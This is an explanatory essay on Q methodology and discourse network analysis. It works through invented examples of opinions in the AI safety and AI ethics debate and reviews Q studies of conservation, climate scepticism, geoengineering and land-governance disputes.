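The researcher gives each participant the statements on shuffled cards and usually asks them to rank the cards from "most disagree" to "most agree". Participants first make three piles, for agree, disagree and everything else. Then they lay the cards out on a grid with a fixed number of spaces in each column, fewest at the two ends. The finished layout is their Q-sort. A researcher may vary the instruction, for example by asking someone to sort the cards as another person would.

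On an ordinary questionnaire, a person can strongly agree with everything. The grid prevents this by making people rank the statements against each other, so every position is relative. A participant who places a card at −1 agrees more with most of the other statements but may still agree with that one. Even someone who agreed with every statement would have to put some in the negative columns.

For this reason, researchers interview participants after the sort where they can. They ask first about the cards at the two ends, then often about some in the middle, since a lack of interest can be revealing too. Brown describes a study of views on animal experiments in which one group, the Absolutists, believed that animals have absolute rights. As a group, they ranked the statement "I could not kill or hurt any living creature needlessly" at 0, while the other two groups ranked it at +3 and +4.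 The Absolutists were dismayed to see this. They had also ranked a statement about protecting laboratory animals from unnecessary abuse at 0, and Brown suggests that some may have played it down to avoid lending legitimacy to the laboratories. A reader who saw only the numbers might conclude that the animal rights activists cared least about cruelty.

### An invented example

The following example is invented and much too small for a real study. Four people, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, sort nine statements about AI risk into five columns, numbered from −2 to +2, which hold 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 statements.

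| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Losing control of advanced AI could end in human extinction | +2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2. Discrimination by today's AI systems is the most urgent problem | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 3. A few companies have too much power over AI | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 4. Governments should pause the training of the largest models | +1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| 5. Outsiders should test powerful systems before release | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
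| 6. Talk of extinction is mostly marketing | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Slowing AI down would do more harm than good | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 8. Better engineering will fix most of AI's problems | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 9. AI will change society about as slowly as electricity did | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because everyone fills the same grid, the squares of each person's nine scores always add up to 12, and those of any two people to 24. If *d* is the difference between where two people put a statement, the correlation between their sorts is

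r = 1 − Σd²/24

Ana and Ben differ by one place on statements 1, 2, 4 and 8 and agree on the rest. Their squared differences add up to 4, so r = 1 − 4/24 = 0.83. Ana and Carla differ by three places on statement 1, two on statements 2 and 6, and one on statements 3, 4 and 7. Their squared differences add up to 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, so r = 1 − 20/24 = 0.17. The value of r ranges from −1 for exactly opposite sorts to 1 for identical ones.

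| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.83 | 1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Carla | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Dev | 0 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 1 |

Ana and Ben share a viewpoint, and so do Carla and Dev. The correlations between the two pairs are close to zero, so knowing how Ana ranked the cards tells us almost nothing about how Dev did. Their viewpoints are unrelated rather than opposed, though observers could easily take them for opposites if they quarrelled in public about statement 1. Opposed viewpoints produce a strongly negative correlation, as in Brown's example, where his own sort and the one he simulated for a "Professor Follet" correlate at −0.67 because statements ranked high in one tend to be ranked low in the other.

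An R analysis of the same table would correlate its rows. Statements 1 and 6 correlate at −0.96 across the four people, so those who worry most about extinction tend to reject the idea that such talk is marketing. Statements 5 and 9 would have to be left out, because a correlation requires variation and all four people placed each statement in the same position. An R analysis would therefore miss the unanimous agreement that a Q study reports.

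### Extracting and rotating the factors

With four people, the pairs are easy to see. Forty people produce 780 correlations, so the researcher needs factor analysis. One common version, principal components analysis, finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the sorts, then the pattern that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each pattern is a factor, and a person's loading on a factor is the correlation between their sort and that factor.

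| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Viewpoint A (rotated) | Viewpoint B (rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Ben | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Carla | 0.74 | −0.62 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Dev | 0.63 | −0.72 | −0.06 | 0.96 |

In the invented example, two components account for 92% of the variation, but neither corresponds to a pair of people. All four people load on component 1, and the two pairs have loadings of opposite sign on component 2. To match the components to the pairs, we can plot each person as a point, with their two loadings as coordinates, and rotate the axes without moving the points. Here a turn of 45 degrees takes one axis almost exactly through Ana and Ben and the other through Carla and Dev.

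The rotated and unrotated loadings fit the data equally well. With rotation, we describe two separate viewpoints, whereas without it we would describe an outlook that all four people share and a dispute that divides them. Both descriptions are true, but a newspaper would probably report them very differently.

A loading has to be large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of a loading is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of statements, and researchers often require a loading of at least

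2.58/√N

which corresponds to the 1% significance level. For 40 statements this is 0.41. For nine it is 0.86, which the loadings of 0.96 pass. N counts statements because in a Q study the statements are the cases and the people are the variables, so recruiting more people does not lower the threshold. Brown calls the standard error "rough and ready". The formula treats each placement as independent of the others, but on a forced grid every card takes a space that another card might have had.

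Next, the researcher flags the sorts that will define each factor. Zabala's program flags a sort automatically if its loading on the factor is significant (at the looser 5% level, 1.96/√N) and the square of that loading exceeds the sum of the squared loadings on all other factors. Someone who loads heavily on two factors usually defines neither, so their sort doesn't shape the viewpoints, even though such people may be the most interesting ones in a study of a polarised debate.

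### Turning a factor back into a ranking

The researcher can now work out how an ideal representative of each viewpoint would sort the cards. People who are closer to the factor count for more. A sort with loading *f* gets the weight

w = f/(1 − f²)

The weight rises steeply as the loading approaches 1. In Brown's example, a sort with a loading of 0.93 gets a weight of 6.88, while one with a loading of 0.72 gets 1.50. In the invented example, the weights within each pair are nearly the same, 11.6 for Ana and Carla and 11.2 for Ben and Dev.

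For each statement, the researcher multiplies each flagged person's score by that person's weight and adds the results. The researcher then subtracts the average of these totals from each total and divides by their standard deviation. This gives the statement's z-score, which shows how far above or below average the viewpoint ranks it. For viewpoint A, the total for statement 1 is 11.6 × 2 + 11.2 × 1, or about 34.5, which gives a z-score of 1.29. Finally, the researcher places the statements back on the grid in order of their z-scores.

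| Statement | A: z-score (column) | B: z-score (column) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extinction | 1.29 (+2) | −0.85 (−1) | 2.14 |
| 2. Discrimination | −0.42 (0) | 1.29 (+2) | 1.71 |
| 3. Company power | 0 (0) | 1.27 (+1) | 1.27 |
| 4. Pause | 1.27 (+1) | −0.42 (0) | 1.69 |
| 5. Outside testing | 0.85 (+1) | 0.85 (+1) | 0 |
| 6. Marketing | −1.71 (−2) | 0 (0) | 1.71 |
| 7. Harm from slowing down | −0.85 (−1) | −1.71 (−2) | 0.85 |
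| 8. Engineering | −0.43 (−1) | −0.43 (−1) | 0 |
| 9. Electricity | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 |

The grid can separate statements with nearly equal scores. In viewpoint A, the statements on extinction and a pause score 1.29 and 1.27, but only one card fits in the +2 column.

To decide which statements separate two viewpoints, researchers estimate how precise the z-scores are. Zabala and Pascual (2016), in *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*, set out the standard calculation. It begins with the reliability of a factor that *p* people define:

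reliability = 0.8p/(1 + 0.8(p − 1))

The 0.8 is the correlation that Q researchers customarily expect between two sorts by the same person on different occasions. They normally assume this figure and do not measure it in each study. The remaining formulas, for standardised scores, are

standard error of a factor's z-scores: SE = √(1 − reliability)

standard error of the difference between two factors: SED = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

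A statement distinguishes two factors if its z-scores on them differ by more than 1.96 × SED (at the 5% level) or 2.58 × SED (at the 1% level). A statement that does not distinguish any pair of factors is a consensus statement.

With two people defining each viewpoint, the reliability is 0.89, the standard error of the scores is 0.33, the standard error of the difference is 0.47 and the 5% threshold is 0.92. The two viewpoints' scores differ by more than this threshold on statements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Viewpoint A is about losing control of AI and supports a pause, while viewpoint B is about discrimination and the power of companies. The other four statements are consensus statements, but of different kinds. Both viewpoints favour outside testing, which might be a basis for policy. Both place the comparison with electricity at 0, perhaps because it is unimportant to both. Zabala and Pascual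 add that a statement may also show consensus because it is ambiguous, or because it is taboo and people avoid taking a position.

Statement 7 is a consensus statement only because the example is so small. Its difference of 0.85 falls just short of the threshold. If ten people had defined each viewpoint and the z-scores had stayed the same, the threshold would have been 0.43 and statement 7 would have been a distinguishing statement. The consensus label therefore means that the test found no significant difference, which is a weaker claim than saying people agree.

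The choice of software can also affect which statements count as consensus. Zabala analysed a well-known set of nine sorts of 33 statements about democracy, and her program identified two consensus statements. PQMethod, the program most Q researchers were using at the time, would have listed five more, because it counts a statement as consensus unless a difference between viewpoints is significant at the 1% level. It also lists those five as distinguishing statements. Researchers who claim that opposed camps agree on certain points should therefore say which rule they used to identify them.

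Last, the researcher interprets each reconstructed sort by reading it as a whole, with particular attention to its two ends and the distinguishing statements, and checking it against the interviews. The researcher also names each viewpoint, because the statistics do not provide a name. Viewpoint B could be called "AI ethics", "present harms" or "corporate accountability", and each name would give readers a different impression.

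### What the analyst's choices can change

The most important choice is how many factors to keep. If an analyst kept only one in the invented example, all four people would load on it between 0.63 and 0.74, and the resulting viewpoint would have outside testing at the top and the harm from slowing down at the bottom. The analyst would then report that the four broadly agree, whereas keeping two factors would lead the analyst to report a division.

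Analysts often keep factors with an eigenvalue above 1. A factor's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared loadings on it. In the example, the four eigenvalues are 1.88, 1.80, 0.20 and 0.12, so the rule keeps two factors. The rule has a serious weakness, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average exactly 1, and some factors would pass even if people had sorted the cards at random. Analysts who use it can therefore hardly ever conclude that there are no shared viewpoints, a result that a fair test of the camps in the AI debate has to allow for. Parallel analysis, another method that Zabala and Pascual list, handles this much better because it compares the eigenvalues with those from random data. Many analysts also require at least two people with significant loadings on each factor.

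Brown, in *The Importance of Factors in Q Methodology*, questions the common assumption that a large eigenvalue makes a viewpoint important. The eigenvalue grows with the number of participants who share the viewpoint, and the researcher chose the participants, so its size does not show how important the viewpoint is. A factor with two people on it may represent two eccentrics or thousands of people from a group the researcher barely sampled.

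The choice between principal components and the older centroid method usually matters less. On the democracy data, Zabala and Pascual found that the loadings from the two methods differed by 0.08 on average. A difference of that size could move a borderline sort over the threshold but would seldom add or remove a viewpoint. Statisticians tend to prefer principal components because it gives one definite solution. Stephenson and his followers like the centroid method partly because it has no single solution, which leaves more room for the analyst's judgement in rotation.

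Rotation gives the analyst the most freedom. Varimax, the usual automatic method, places the axes so that, as far as possible, each person loads heavily on one factor and close to zero on the others. In judgemental rotation, the analyst turns the axes by hand, following a hunch or something they know about the participants. In his example, Brown noticed that one participant in the online discussion, "Martin", had cited the psychologist Fred Kerlinger with approval. He turned the axes by about 70 degrees so that one of them ran between Martin's sort and Kerlinger's. He reports that an automatic analysis would have given essentially the same result in this case, but that the two approaches often differ.

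Brown defends judgemental rotation as a way to explore possibilities that a formula would miss. But a researcher who already believes an AI safety camp exists could run an axis through a famous safety researcher's sort and then describe the people whose sorts are nearby. The correlations between sorts limit this, because no rotation can bring together two people whose sorts are unrelated. Publishing the automatic solution next to the judgemental one would let readers see how much the result depends on the researcher's judgement.

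### Does the method measure what it promises?

Kampen and Tamás (2014), two researchers outside the field, made the most sweeping criticism of Q in recent years. For *Overly ambitious*, they reviewed the recommended practices, conducted a systematic review of published studies and audited the method. They concluded that Q does not deliver the insight into human subjectivity it promises, and does not deal adequately with threats to the validity of the more modest claims it could legitimately make. They therefore consider the method unsuitable for the scientific study of subjectivity, and suspect whether one believes that researchers discover social facts or that people construct them.

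Brown, Danielson and van Exel (2014), in *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect*, answered that the audit contained many errors of fact and understanding, and compared the critics' resistance to the Medicis' stance toward Galileo. Their reply covers the nature of subjectivity, the sampling of statements from the concourse, the role of factor analysis, the forced grid, the ratio of participants to statements, and researcher bias.

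The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Q researchers use "subjectivity" to mean a person's point of view as they express it. Brown argues in the *Primer* that questions of validity therefore matter less, because no external standard exists for judging someone's view of their own opinion. This is reasonable for a single sort, since nobody can correct Ana if she puts extinction at +2. But it is a poor defence of a factor, which depends on a series of decisions by the researcher, any of which could have been different.

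The forced grid seems the easiest to defend. It loses some information about how strongly people agree overall, but it makes their sorts comparable and shows what they would give up. The sampling of statements is harder to defend. A random sample requires a complete list, which doesn't exist for a concourse, so nobody can calculate how much the results would change with a different Q-set. The only real test is for another researcher to draw a new set from the same debate and see whether similar viewpoints appear. As for the ratio of participants to statements, conventional factor analysts like to have many more cases than variables, and a study of 40 people and 40 statements has one case per variable. Brown answers in the *Primer* that once a few people have defined a viewpoint, more participants would barely change its scores, which researchers can partly check.

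The argument continues in *Beyond a set of procedures* (2025), which argues that describing Q by its procedures obscures its philosophical depth. For a map of the AI debate, the procedures matter more, because a critic will want to know whether small changes in method would produce a different map.

### Bootstrapping the viewpoints

Zabala and Pascual partly address this problem with bootstrapping, a general statistical technique that gives each statement its own margin of error. The standard formulas give every statement in a factor the same margin, based on how many people define the factor, whether or not they agreed about that statement. In a study with 30 participants, for example, a computer draws 30 sorts at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It runs the whole analysis on this new sample, then repeats the procedure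 thousands of times. A statement's position is secure if its z-score changes little across the samples.

Factors have no fixed order or direction. Viewpoint A may come out as factor 2 in one repetition, or with all its signs reversed, and averaging the repetitions would then be meaningless. Zabala and Pascual's program therefore correlates the factors from each repetition with the original ones, then reorders or flips them where necessary before combining the results.

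They tried it on the democracy data, with three factors and 2,000 repetitions. Only seven of the nine people reliably represented their viewpoints. One of the other two, whom the standard analysis had used to define a factor, qualified for it in only 59% of the repetitions. In the three factors, 6, 2 and 14 of the 33 statements respectively changed position, always by a single column. Fewer statements were distinguishing. The three viewpoints remained, but the details of one were much less certain than the standard analysis had suggested.

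This tests Brown's claim about additional participants, which holds up only moderately well on a very small data set. Zabala and Pascual also cite John Fairweather, who reanalysed parts of three studies and found that interpretations could change remarkably when a study had more than two factors or when few people represented a factor well.

Bootstrapping also has a problem with small samples. Zabala and Pascual's simulations suggest that it is highly accurate with 45 or more participants, but many Q studies have fewer. *Risk communication and adaptive behaviour in flood-prone areas of Austria* applied it to homeowners' views, with 20 participants and 5,000 repetitions. More repetitions make the calculation more stable, but they add no information beyond what the 20 people provided. Bootstrapping does not test the selection of statements either, because every repetition uses the same cards.

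### What a small P-set can and cannot show

If several people who had no need to agree rank forty statements in much the same unusual way, a shared viewpoint exists. Such agreement is very unlikely to arise by chance, since even the nine cards of the invented example fit the grid in 15,120 different ways. A researcher can therefore establish that a viewpoint exists from a few people, much as a biologist can describe a new species from a few specimens. The viewpoint is still a composite, and it's possible that nobody holds it exactly as it appears in the factor.

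A small P-set cannot show how common a viewpoint is. Two of the four people in the invented example hold viewpoint A, but this doesn't mean that half the people in the AI debate do. Ana and Ben are there because the researcher invited them, and if six of Ben's colleagues had also been invited, viewpoint A might have had eight of the ten participants. Brown makes this limit clear in the *Primer* and leaves the counting to surveys. Zabala suggests using the results of a Q study to build a short test that identifies the viewpoints in a larger population.

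A Q study also cannot show that a viewpoint does not exist. The invented P-set contains no accelerationist, and all four people gave a negative ranking to the statement that slowing AI down would do more harm than good. A careless reader might conclude from this that nobody in the debate believes the statement.

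## What did Q studies reveal about environmental disputes?

Conservationists have had a quarrel much like the one between AI safety and AI ethics. In 2012 Peter Kareiva, Michelle Marvier and a co-author started a debate about what became known as the "new conservation" with their essay "Conservation in the Anthropocene". Kareiva and Marvier argued that pristine nature does not exist, that nature can be surprisingly resilient, and that conservationists must respect human rights and work with corporations. Opponents such as the biologists Michael Soulé and E. O. Wilson replied that new conservationists exaggerated nature's resilience, ignored the planet's limits and neglected nearly intact wildernesses.

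New and traditional conservationists both wanted to protect nature, but they disagreed partly about why. The new conservationists stressed what nature does for people, while the traditional ones stressed its value in itself. They argued in journals, mostly in articles that took one side. Heather Tallis and Jane Lubchenco, who wanted a broader debate, complained that the existing one was "dominated by only a few voices, nearly all of them men's".

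### Thirty conservationists at a congress

Holmes, Sandbrook and Fisher (2016), in *Understanding conservationists’ perspectives on the new‐conservation debate*, sought the views of conservationists who had stayed out of the published argument. They collected 108 statements from the articles that launched the debate and those that cited them, then cut these to a Q-set of 38. At a 2015 conservation biology congress in France, they asked 30 of the roughly 2,000 delegates to sort the statements. Seventeen were academics and 13 worked for non-governmental organisations.

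The analysis produced three viewpoints, defined by 9, 9 and 7 people. The other five did not fit clearly into any one of them. Holmes and colleagues named the viewpoints market scepticism, traditional conservation 2.0 and nearly new conservation. The table gives some of the scores, on a grid from −4 to +4.

| Statement (shortened) | Market scepticism | Traditional conservation 2.0 | Nearly new conservation |
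|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation should work with capitalism | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Corporations can be a positive force | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Pristine nature does not exist | +3 | −2 | +3 |
| Most goals require strictly protected areas | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Conserving nature for its own sake should be a goal | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| Goals should rest on ethical values | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| Maintaining biological diversity should be a goal | +2 | +4 | +3 |
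| People affected by conservation should have a voice, as an ethical imperative | +3 | +3 | +2 |

Two of these viewpoints roughly match the public camps. Adherents of traditional conservation 2.0 put nature first, but they also valued farmland and other heavily modified landscapes, which the published traditionalists had neglected in favour of wilderness. Holmes and colleagues wonder whether Soulé's position might be an "ultraorthodox view held by a small minority". Adherents of nearly new conservation were friendly to corporations, as expected, but they cared more about doing no harm to poor people (+4) than about improving everyone's well-being (0), which Kareiva and Marvier had treated as an aim in itself.

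The surprising view was market scepticism. Its adherents agreed with the new conservationists that pristine nature is a myth and that people matter, but they distrusted corporations and thought the world's rich had to consume less. Anyone who knew only the two public camps would have misjudged their position on at least one question. This view was almost absent from the published debate, though common among social scientists who study conservation and publish in other journals.

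Holmes and colleagues took their statements from the literature of a two-sided argument, but still found this third position because participants could combine the statements in ways the leading authors had not. A Q-set drawn from a polarised debate can therefore reveal people outside the two poles, provided what they care about at least comes up in the debate.

The viewpoints also overlap. When we correlate the three sorts reconstructed from the published scores, we get 0.49 between traditional conservation 2.0 and nearly new conservation, 0.53 between nearly new conservation and market scepticism, and 0.54 between market scepticism and traditional conservation 2.0. Viewpoints that were opposed in the usual sense would correlate negatively. Part of the overlap comes from statements that hardly any conservationist would accept, such as the claim that humans are separate from nature, which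 scores −4 in all three. Even so, the two viewpoints closest to the opposing camps rank the statements fairly similarly.

Some of these results are less impressive because of how the researchers recruited people. They sought out delegates with known positions and stopped only when their sample included both of the published positions as well as others, so something like the two camps was likely to appear. The congress had also featured a debate between Kareiva and the economist Clive Spash, a critic of market-based conservation, and large sections of the audience gave Spash a standing ovation. This may have made delegates think more about capitalism than they otherwise would have. Holmes and colleagues suggested that "a large number of conservationists" hold the market-sceptical view. That can't be inferred from nine people chosen for their variety, and the researchers recommended a survey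 to find out.

### From thirty people to nine thousand

The same three researchers and two colleagues then carried out that survey, reported in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues, 2019). They asked people online to rate 38 statements, nearly all from the Q study, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Between March 2017 and May 2018 they gathered 9,264 usable responses from 149 countries.

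One of the Q study's eight consensus statements was that highlighting human domination of the planet might be used to justify further damage. It was later dropped because participants had not interpreted it consistently. So at least one apparent agreement may have come from ambiguity, as Zabala and Pascual warned can happen.

Sandbrook and colleagues correlated statements instead of people, so this was an R study. They found three dimensions:

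- people-centred conservation, about the role of people as participants and stakeholders
- science-led ecocentrism, about using science to protect species and ecosystems
- conservation through capitalism, about corporations and markets

Their statistical criteria allowed up to five dimensions. They chose three because these made theoretical sense and appeared in two separate random thirds of the data. They then tested the result on the remaining third.

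The researchers found no distinct clusters among the respondents. If the public picture were right, most respondents would have fallen into two clusters, with new conservationists scoring high on people and capitalism and low on ecocentrism, and traditional conservationists the reverse. The researchers fitted 126 statistical models, which allowed for one to nine clusters of 14 different shapes. Unlike the Harvard researchers who sorted comments to the White House into six worldviews, they used a procedure that could have found two camps, several or none. However, it only looked for clusters on the three dimensions, so it would have missed camps that differed on other questions.

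The survey also measured how common these views were, which the Q study could not do. Holding the new-conservation position in full means opposing science-led ecocentrism, and only 2.3% of respondents did. Holding the traditional position in full means opposing people-centred conservation, and only 5.4% did. So at most 7.7% of respondents fully held either of the two positions that had dominated the journals.

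Many more respondents, 28.1%, opposed conservation through capitalism. At most 5.4% can have opposed both this and people-centred conservation, so at least 22.7% opposed capitalism's role but did not oppose the focus on people. This is the main combination of views in market scepticism, although the survey did not test whether these respondents shared the rest of that viewpoint. The position that was missing in 2015 was therefore far more common among respondents than either of the famous ones.

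How much support markets appear to have among conservationists depends on the question. According to the Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Conservationists share ‘core aims’ but clash over ways forward, study finds*, only 52% of respondents thought conservation should work with capitalism, but 84% thought corporations could be a positive force. About 73% saw a risk that economic reasons for protecting species would displace other reasons. Many respondents evidently saw both uses and dangers in markets, so campaigners on either side could support their case with an accurate percentage.

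### Three viewpoints but no camps

The Q study found three viewpoints, while the survey found that people were spread out, with no clear gaps dividing them into camps. These results are compatible because a factor in a Q study describes a recognisable way of ranking the issues, and people can be closer to one factor than another without forming separate groups.

The format also matters, because people who rate statements one at a time can agree both that conservation should benefit people and that it should protect nature for its own sake, but on a Q grid they have to decide which statement goes higher. Sandbrook and colleagues concede that their survey did not force anyone to reveal a position on such trade-offs, which may partly explain why most people supported both. Two directors of a wildlife charity could give the same survey answers and still disagree over whether to spend next year's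 money on a village or a forest reserve.

The sample was also unrepresentative. The survey link spread through mailing lists and social media, and the responses over-represented highly educated people from wealthy and English-speaking countries. Both studies left out much the same perspectives, because the survey reused statements from the Q study, which had taken them from journal articles. Neither covers indigenous ways of thinking about nature in much detail. Researchers can use a large survey to count the people who hold known views, but not to discover views missing from its questions.

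The survey helps explain why the public debate differed so much from views within the profession. The debate's main protagonists were senior North Americans. Senior respondents were more favourable to conservation through capitalism, while those with social-science training were less so. Respondents from North America and Oceania leaned most towards science-led ecocentrism, and those from Africa, Asia and South and Central America more strongly favoured people-centred conservation. A few prominent people could therefore disagree sincerely and still leave out many of their colleagues' views.

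The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics looks similar to the one in conservation. Both groups want to prevent harm, a few well-known people have done much of the public arguing, and each side accuses the other of neglecting what matters most. The conservation case suggests looking closely at attitudes to companies. People who agree that losing control of AI is a serious danger may disagree about whether to work inside the companies that build it, and critics of those companies may not share that fear. If views on the danger and views on the companies are only loosely related, the labels "safety" and "ethics" will hide some common combinations of the two, as two labels did in conservation.

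But the comparison is limited, because conservationists share a profession and a broad aim. The survey excluded anyone who had never worked in conservation, and it did not study mining companies or ranchers, who might want the land for something else. An equivalent AI survey would include only people who work on reducing AI's harms, which would leave out most accelerationists. It could show that safety and ethics are less divided than they sound, but not that the whole AI debate has no camps.

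### Sceptics and geoengineers

Researchers had been using Q to look inside apparently unified groups long before this. In *Seeking sustainability discourses with Q methodology*, Barry and Proops (1999) recommended it to ecological economists based on their research into Britain's Local Employment and Trading Systems, whose members trade goods and services without ordinary money. They presented Q as a way to discover the variety of discourses among individuals. That variety may not be visible from outside, where joining such a scheme can look like a single green position. Their paper mainly argued for the method and did not overturn a well-known picture of a dispute.

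Climate scepticism is a better test, because public argument tends to treat sceptics as one camp. In *What sceptics believe*, Hobson and Niemeyer (2013) studied how residents of the Australian Capital Region reacted to projected climate change, and described five discourses of scepticism. They also gave participants scenarios of how their region's climate might change and held a deliberative forum, where participants discussed the issue at length. Both the scenarios and the forum led some participants to switch discourses, which Hobson and Niemeyer call "discourse migration".

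These shifts in position rarely lasted, and participants seldom gave up scepticism altogether. *Clearing the air?* (2012), a summary of the study in Public Understanding of Science, is a little more hopeful and stresses that many sceptics did shift. Both accounts can be true, since many participants may have shifted only temporarily. A workshop meant to reconcile AI camps could have the same problem. A second Q-sort at the end of the day might show that participants' views had converged, but only a later one could show whether the change lasted.

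As with advanced AI, people were arguing about climate geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) before anyone had built it at scale, so they could not settle the argument by pointing to its record. Cairns and Stirling (2014), in *'Maintaining Planetary Systems' or 'Concentrating Global Power'?*, had 35 people from Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan sort 48 statements about geoengineering between December 2012 and February 2013. They found four framings: that more research is the minimum, that people are engineers with a planet to maintain, that geoengineering is a political project, and that the emphasis should be on carbon.

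Much of this confirmed what an observer would expect. Cairns and Stirling report a strong polarity between people who stressed the advantages of geoengineering as a whole and people who stressed its drawbacks, which confirms the division seen in the public debate. They also found other differences that would be lost by sorting everyone as for or against.

Cairns and Stirling also noticed that people used the word "geoengineering" very loosely. They doubt that a better definition would help much, because people with different framings will disagree about which definition is useful. The looseness also lets people with different interests talk about the subject in the same terms, much as Hajer's storylines did for acid rain. "Artificial general intelligence" may have the same problem. Even if a committee agreed on a definition, its members could still disagree about whether artificial general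 intelligence was a scientific goal or a bid for power.

### Do viewpoints follow the job?

A Q study is needed to map a debate only if people's employers don't determine their views. Siangulube's study of land forums in Kalomo District, Zambia, gives mixed evidence on whether they do. He found three viewpoints among 25 people from government, civil society, business, research and local communities.

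Thirteen of them saw the forums as democratic institutions that let ordinary people take part. This group included members of women's groups, traditional leaders, researchers and someone from business. Eight, made up of seven government officials and one business representative, thought the forums should support economic growth and market-based solutions. The remaining four, three from non-governmental organisations and one from a tobacco company, saw the forums as a way to correct imbalances of power.

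A person's job was a good guide to their viewpoint among officials but not among business people, since the three business participants held three different viewpoints. The officials may have agreed because they share responsibilities, or because Siangulube found some participants through other participants' recommendations. In the AI debate, it would be unwise to assume that everyone at an AI company, or everyone at a university, thinks alike.

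The scores also show that a viewpoint's name can mislead. Siangulube called the largest viewpoint "democratic institutions for equitable and inclusive decision-making", yet its adherents gave −2 to the statement that the forums allow equitable participation. They gave +3 to the statement that the forums create an environment for marginalised people to take part, so they may have thought that people could take part but not as equals.

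Dugasseh, Adams and Zandersen (2024), in *Actor Perceptions of the Governance Framework and Non-Carbon Benefits*, found an even looser connection in Ghana, where they studied a programme to stop cocoa farming from destroying forest. Thirty people sorted 58 statements, which produced four viewpoints. Officials dominated one viewpoint and farmers another, but all four included farmers.

### Named camps and common ground

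None of these studies found exactly the camps that people already talked about, though most of those camps were real. The number of viewpoints a study finds is weak evidence on its own, since Siangulube's first analysis produced eight and he kept three. A viewpoint is more informative when it combines opinions that people thought did not go together, as market scepticism did.

Other studies have found similar surprises. *When and how to use Q methodology to understand perspectives*, a review of 52 conservation studies, reports that researchers found hidden views, and points of consensus that helped people make progress on difficult disagreements. But researchers who find only the two sides everyone expected have less to write about, so the published studies may make the public picture of a dispute seem wrong more often than it is.

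Holmes and colleagues found eight consensus statements. Two were about giving a voice to people affected by conservation, and two were about the value of modified landscapes and non-native species. Another said that conservation must benefit poor people because this is an ethical imperative, but it ranked at 0 or +1 in all three viewpoints, which indicates at most weak agreement. The aim of maintaining biological diversity ranked at +2 or higher in all three, but it did not count as a consensus statement because its ranking differed too much between them.

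In Zambia, all three viewpoints included agreement (+2) with the statement that the forums help reconcile official laws with traditional customs. In Ghana, Dugasseh and colleagues found consensus on only one of 58 statements, that the local system of forest management gives people a platform for dialogue and collaboration. But in interviews, some farmers complained that they were not fully represented at the meetings where others made the key decisions.

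People in these disputes agreed most readily on broad aims and on hearing everyone, but they divided over who would bear the burdens or hold the power. Sandbrook and colleagues measured this in their survey with a polarisation score, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, 0.5 when answers are spread evenly over the scale and 1 when people split into two equal and separate groups. Maintaining biological diversity scored 0.093. The most divisive statement, that displacing people to make space for protected areas is acceptable, scored 0.418.

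## How can coalitions be read from what actors say in public?

A Q study needs people who will spend about an hour sorting cards, and a minister or the chief executive of an AI company may well refuse. But such people speak in public at hearings, in newspapers and in replies to government consultations. Discourse network analysis, developed by the political scientist Philip Leifeld, uses these statements to identify who takes the same side on the same claims.

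### From texts to records

The researcher chooses a set of texts and draws up a list of claims. Coders then read the texts and mark every passage in which someone supports or rejects a claim on the list. For each statement, Leifeld has them record who made it, which claim it concerns, whether the speaker agrees or disagrees, and the date. For example, if a newspaper quoted the head of an AI company on 3 March as calling compulsory safety tests premature, the coder would enter the company, the claim "The law should require outside tests before release", disagreement, and 3 March.

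Before coding statements, the researcher has to decide whether the actors are people or organisations. If an AI company's researchers publicly contradict its executives, coding by organisation gives one actor with contradictory views, while coding by person gives several actors who disagree.

Coders must record whether actors agree or disagree with a claim, because opponents often talk about the same things. In Leifeld's example, some people defend nuclear power because they think it causes less lung cancer near the plant, and others oppose it because they think radiation causes more cancer. If coders recorded only the topic, the analysis would put both groups on the same side because both talk about health.

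Researchers usually count each position once per actor, however often the actor repeats it, because the number of repetitions partly reflects how often journalists choose to quote that actor.

### An invented AI debate

In this invented example, a safety institute, a civil rights group, an AI developer and an investment firm have all spoken about AI within a few months. A plus means the actor supported the claim, a minus means it rejected the claim, and a blank means it said nothing about it.

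| Claim | Institute | Rights group | Developer | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI should benefit everyone | + | + | + | + |
| 2. Losing control of advanced AI is a serious danger | + | − | + | |
| 3. The law should require outside tests before release | + | + | − | |
| 4. Developers should pay for harm their systems cause | + | + | − | − |
| 5. Strict rules would let China take the lead | − | | + | + |

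For each pair of actors, the researcher counts two things:

congruence = claims that both support + claims that both reject

conflict = claims that one supports and the other rejects

The institute and the rights group agree on claims 1, 3 and 4 and disagree on claim 2, so their congruence is 3 and their conflict is 1. The researcher subtracts conflict from congruence to get 2, then divides by the average number of claims the two actors addressed, because an actor who comments on everything will agree with almost everybody about something. The institute addressed five claims and the rights group four, an average of 4.5, so their score is 2/4.5 = 0.44.

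| Pair | Claims both addressed | Congruence | Conflict | Difference | Difference ÷ average activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute and rights group | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Institute and developer | 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Institute and investor | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 |
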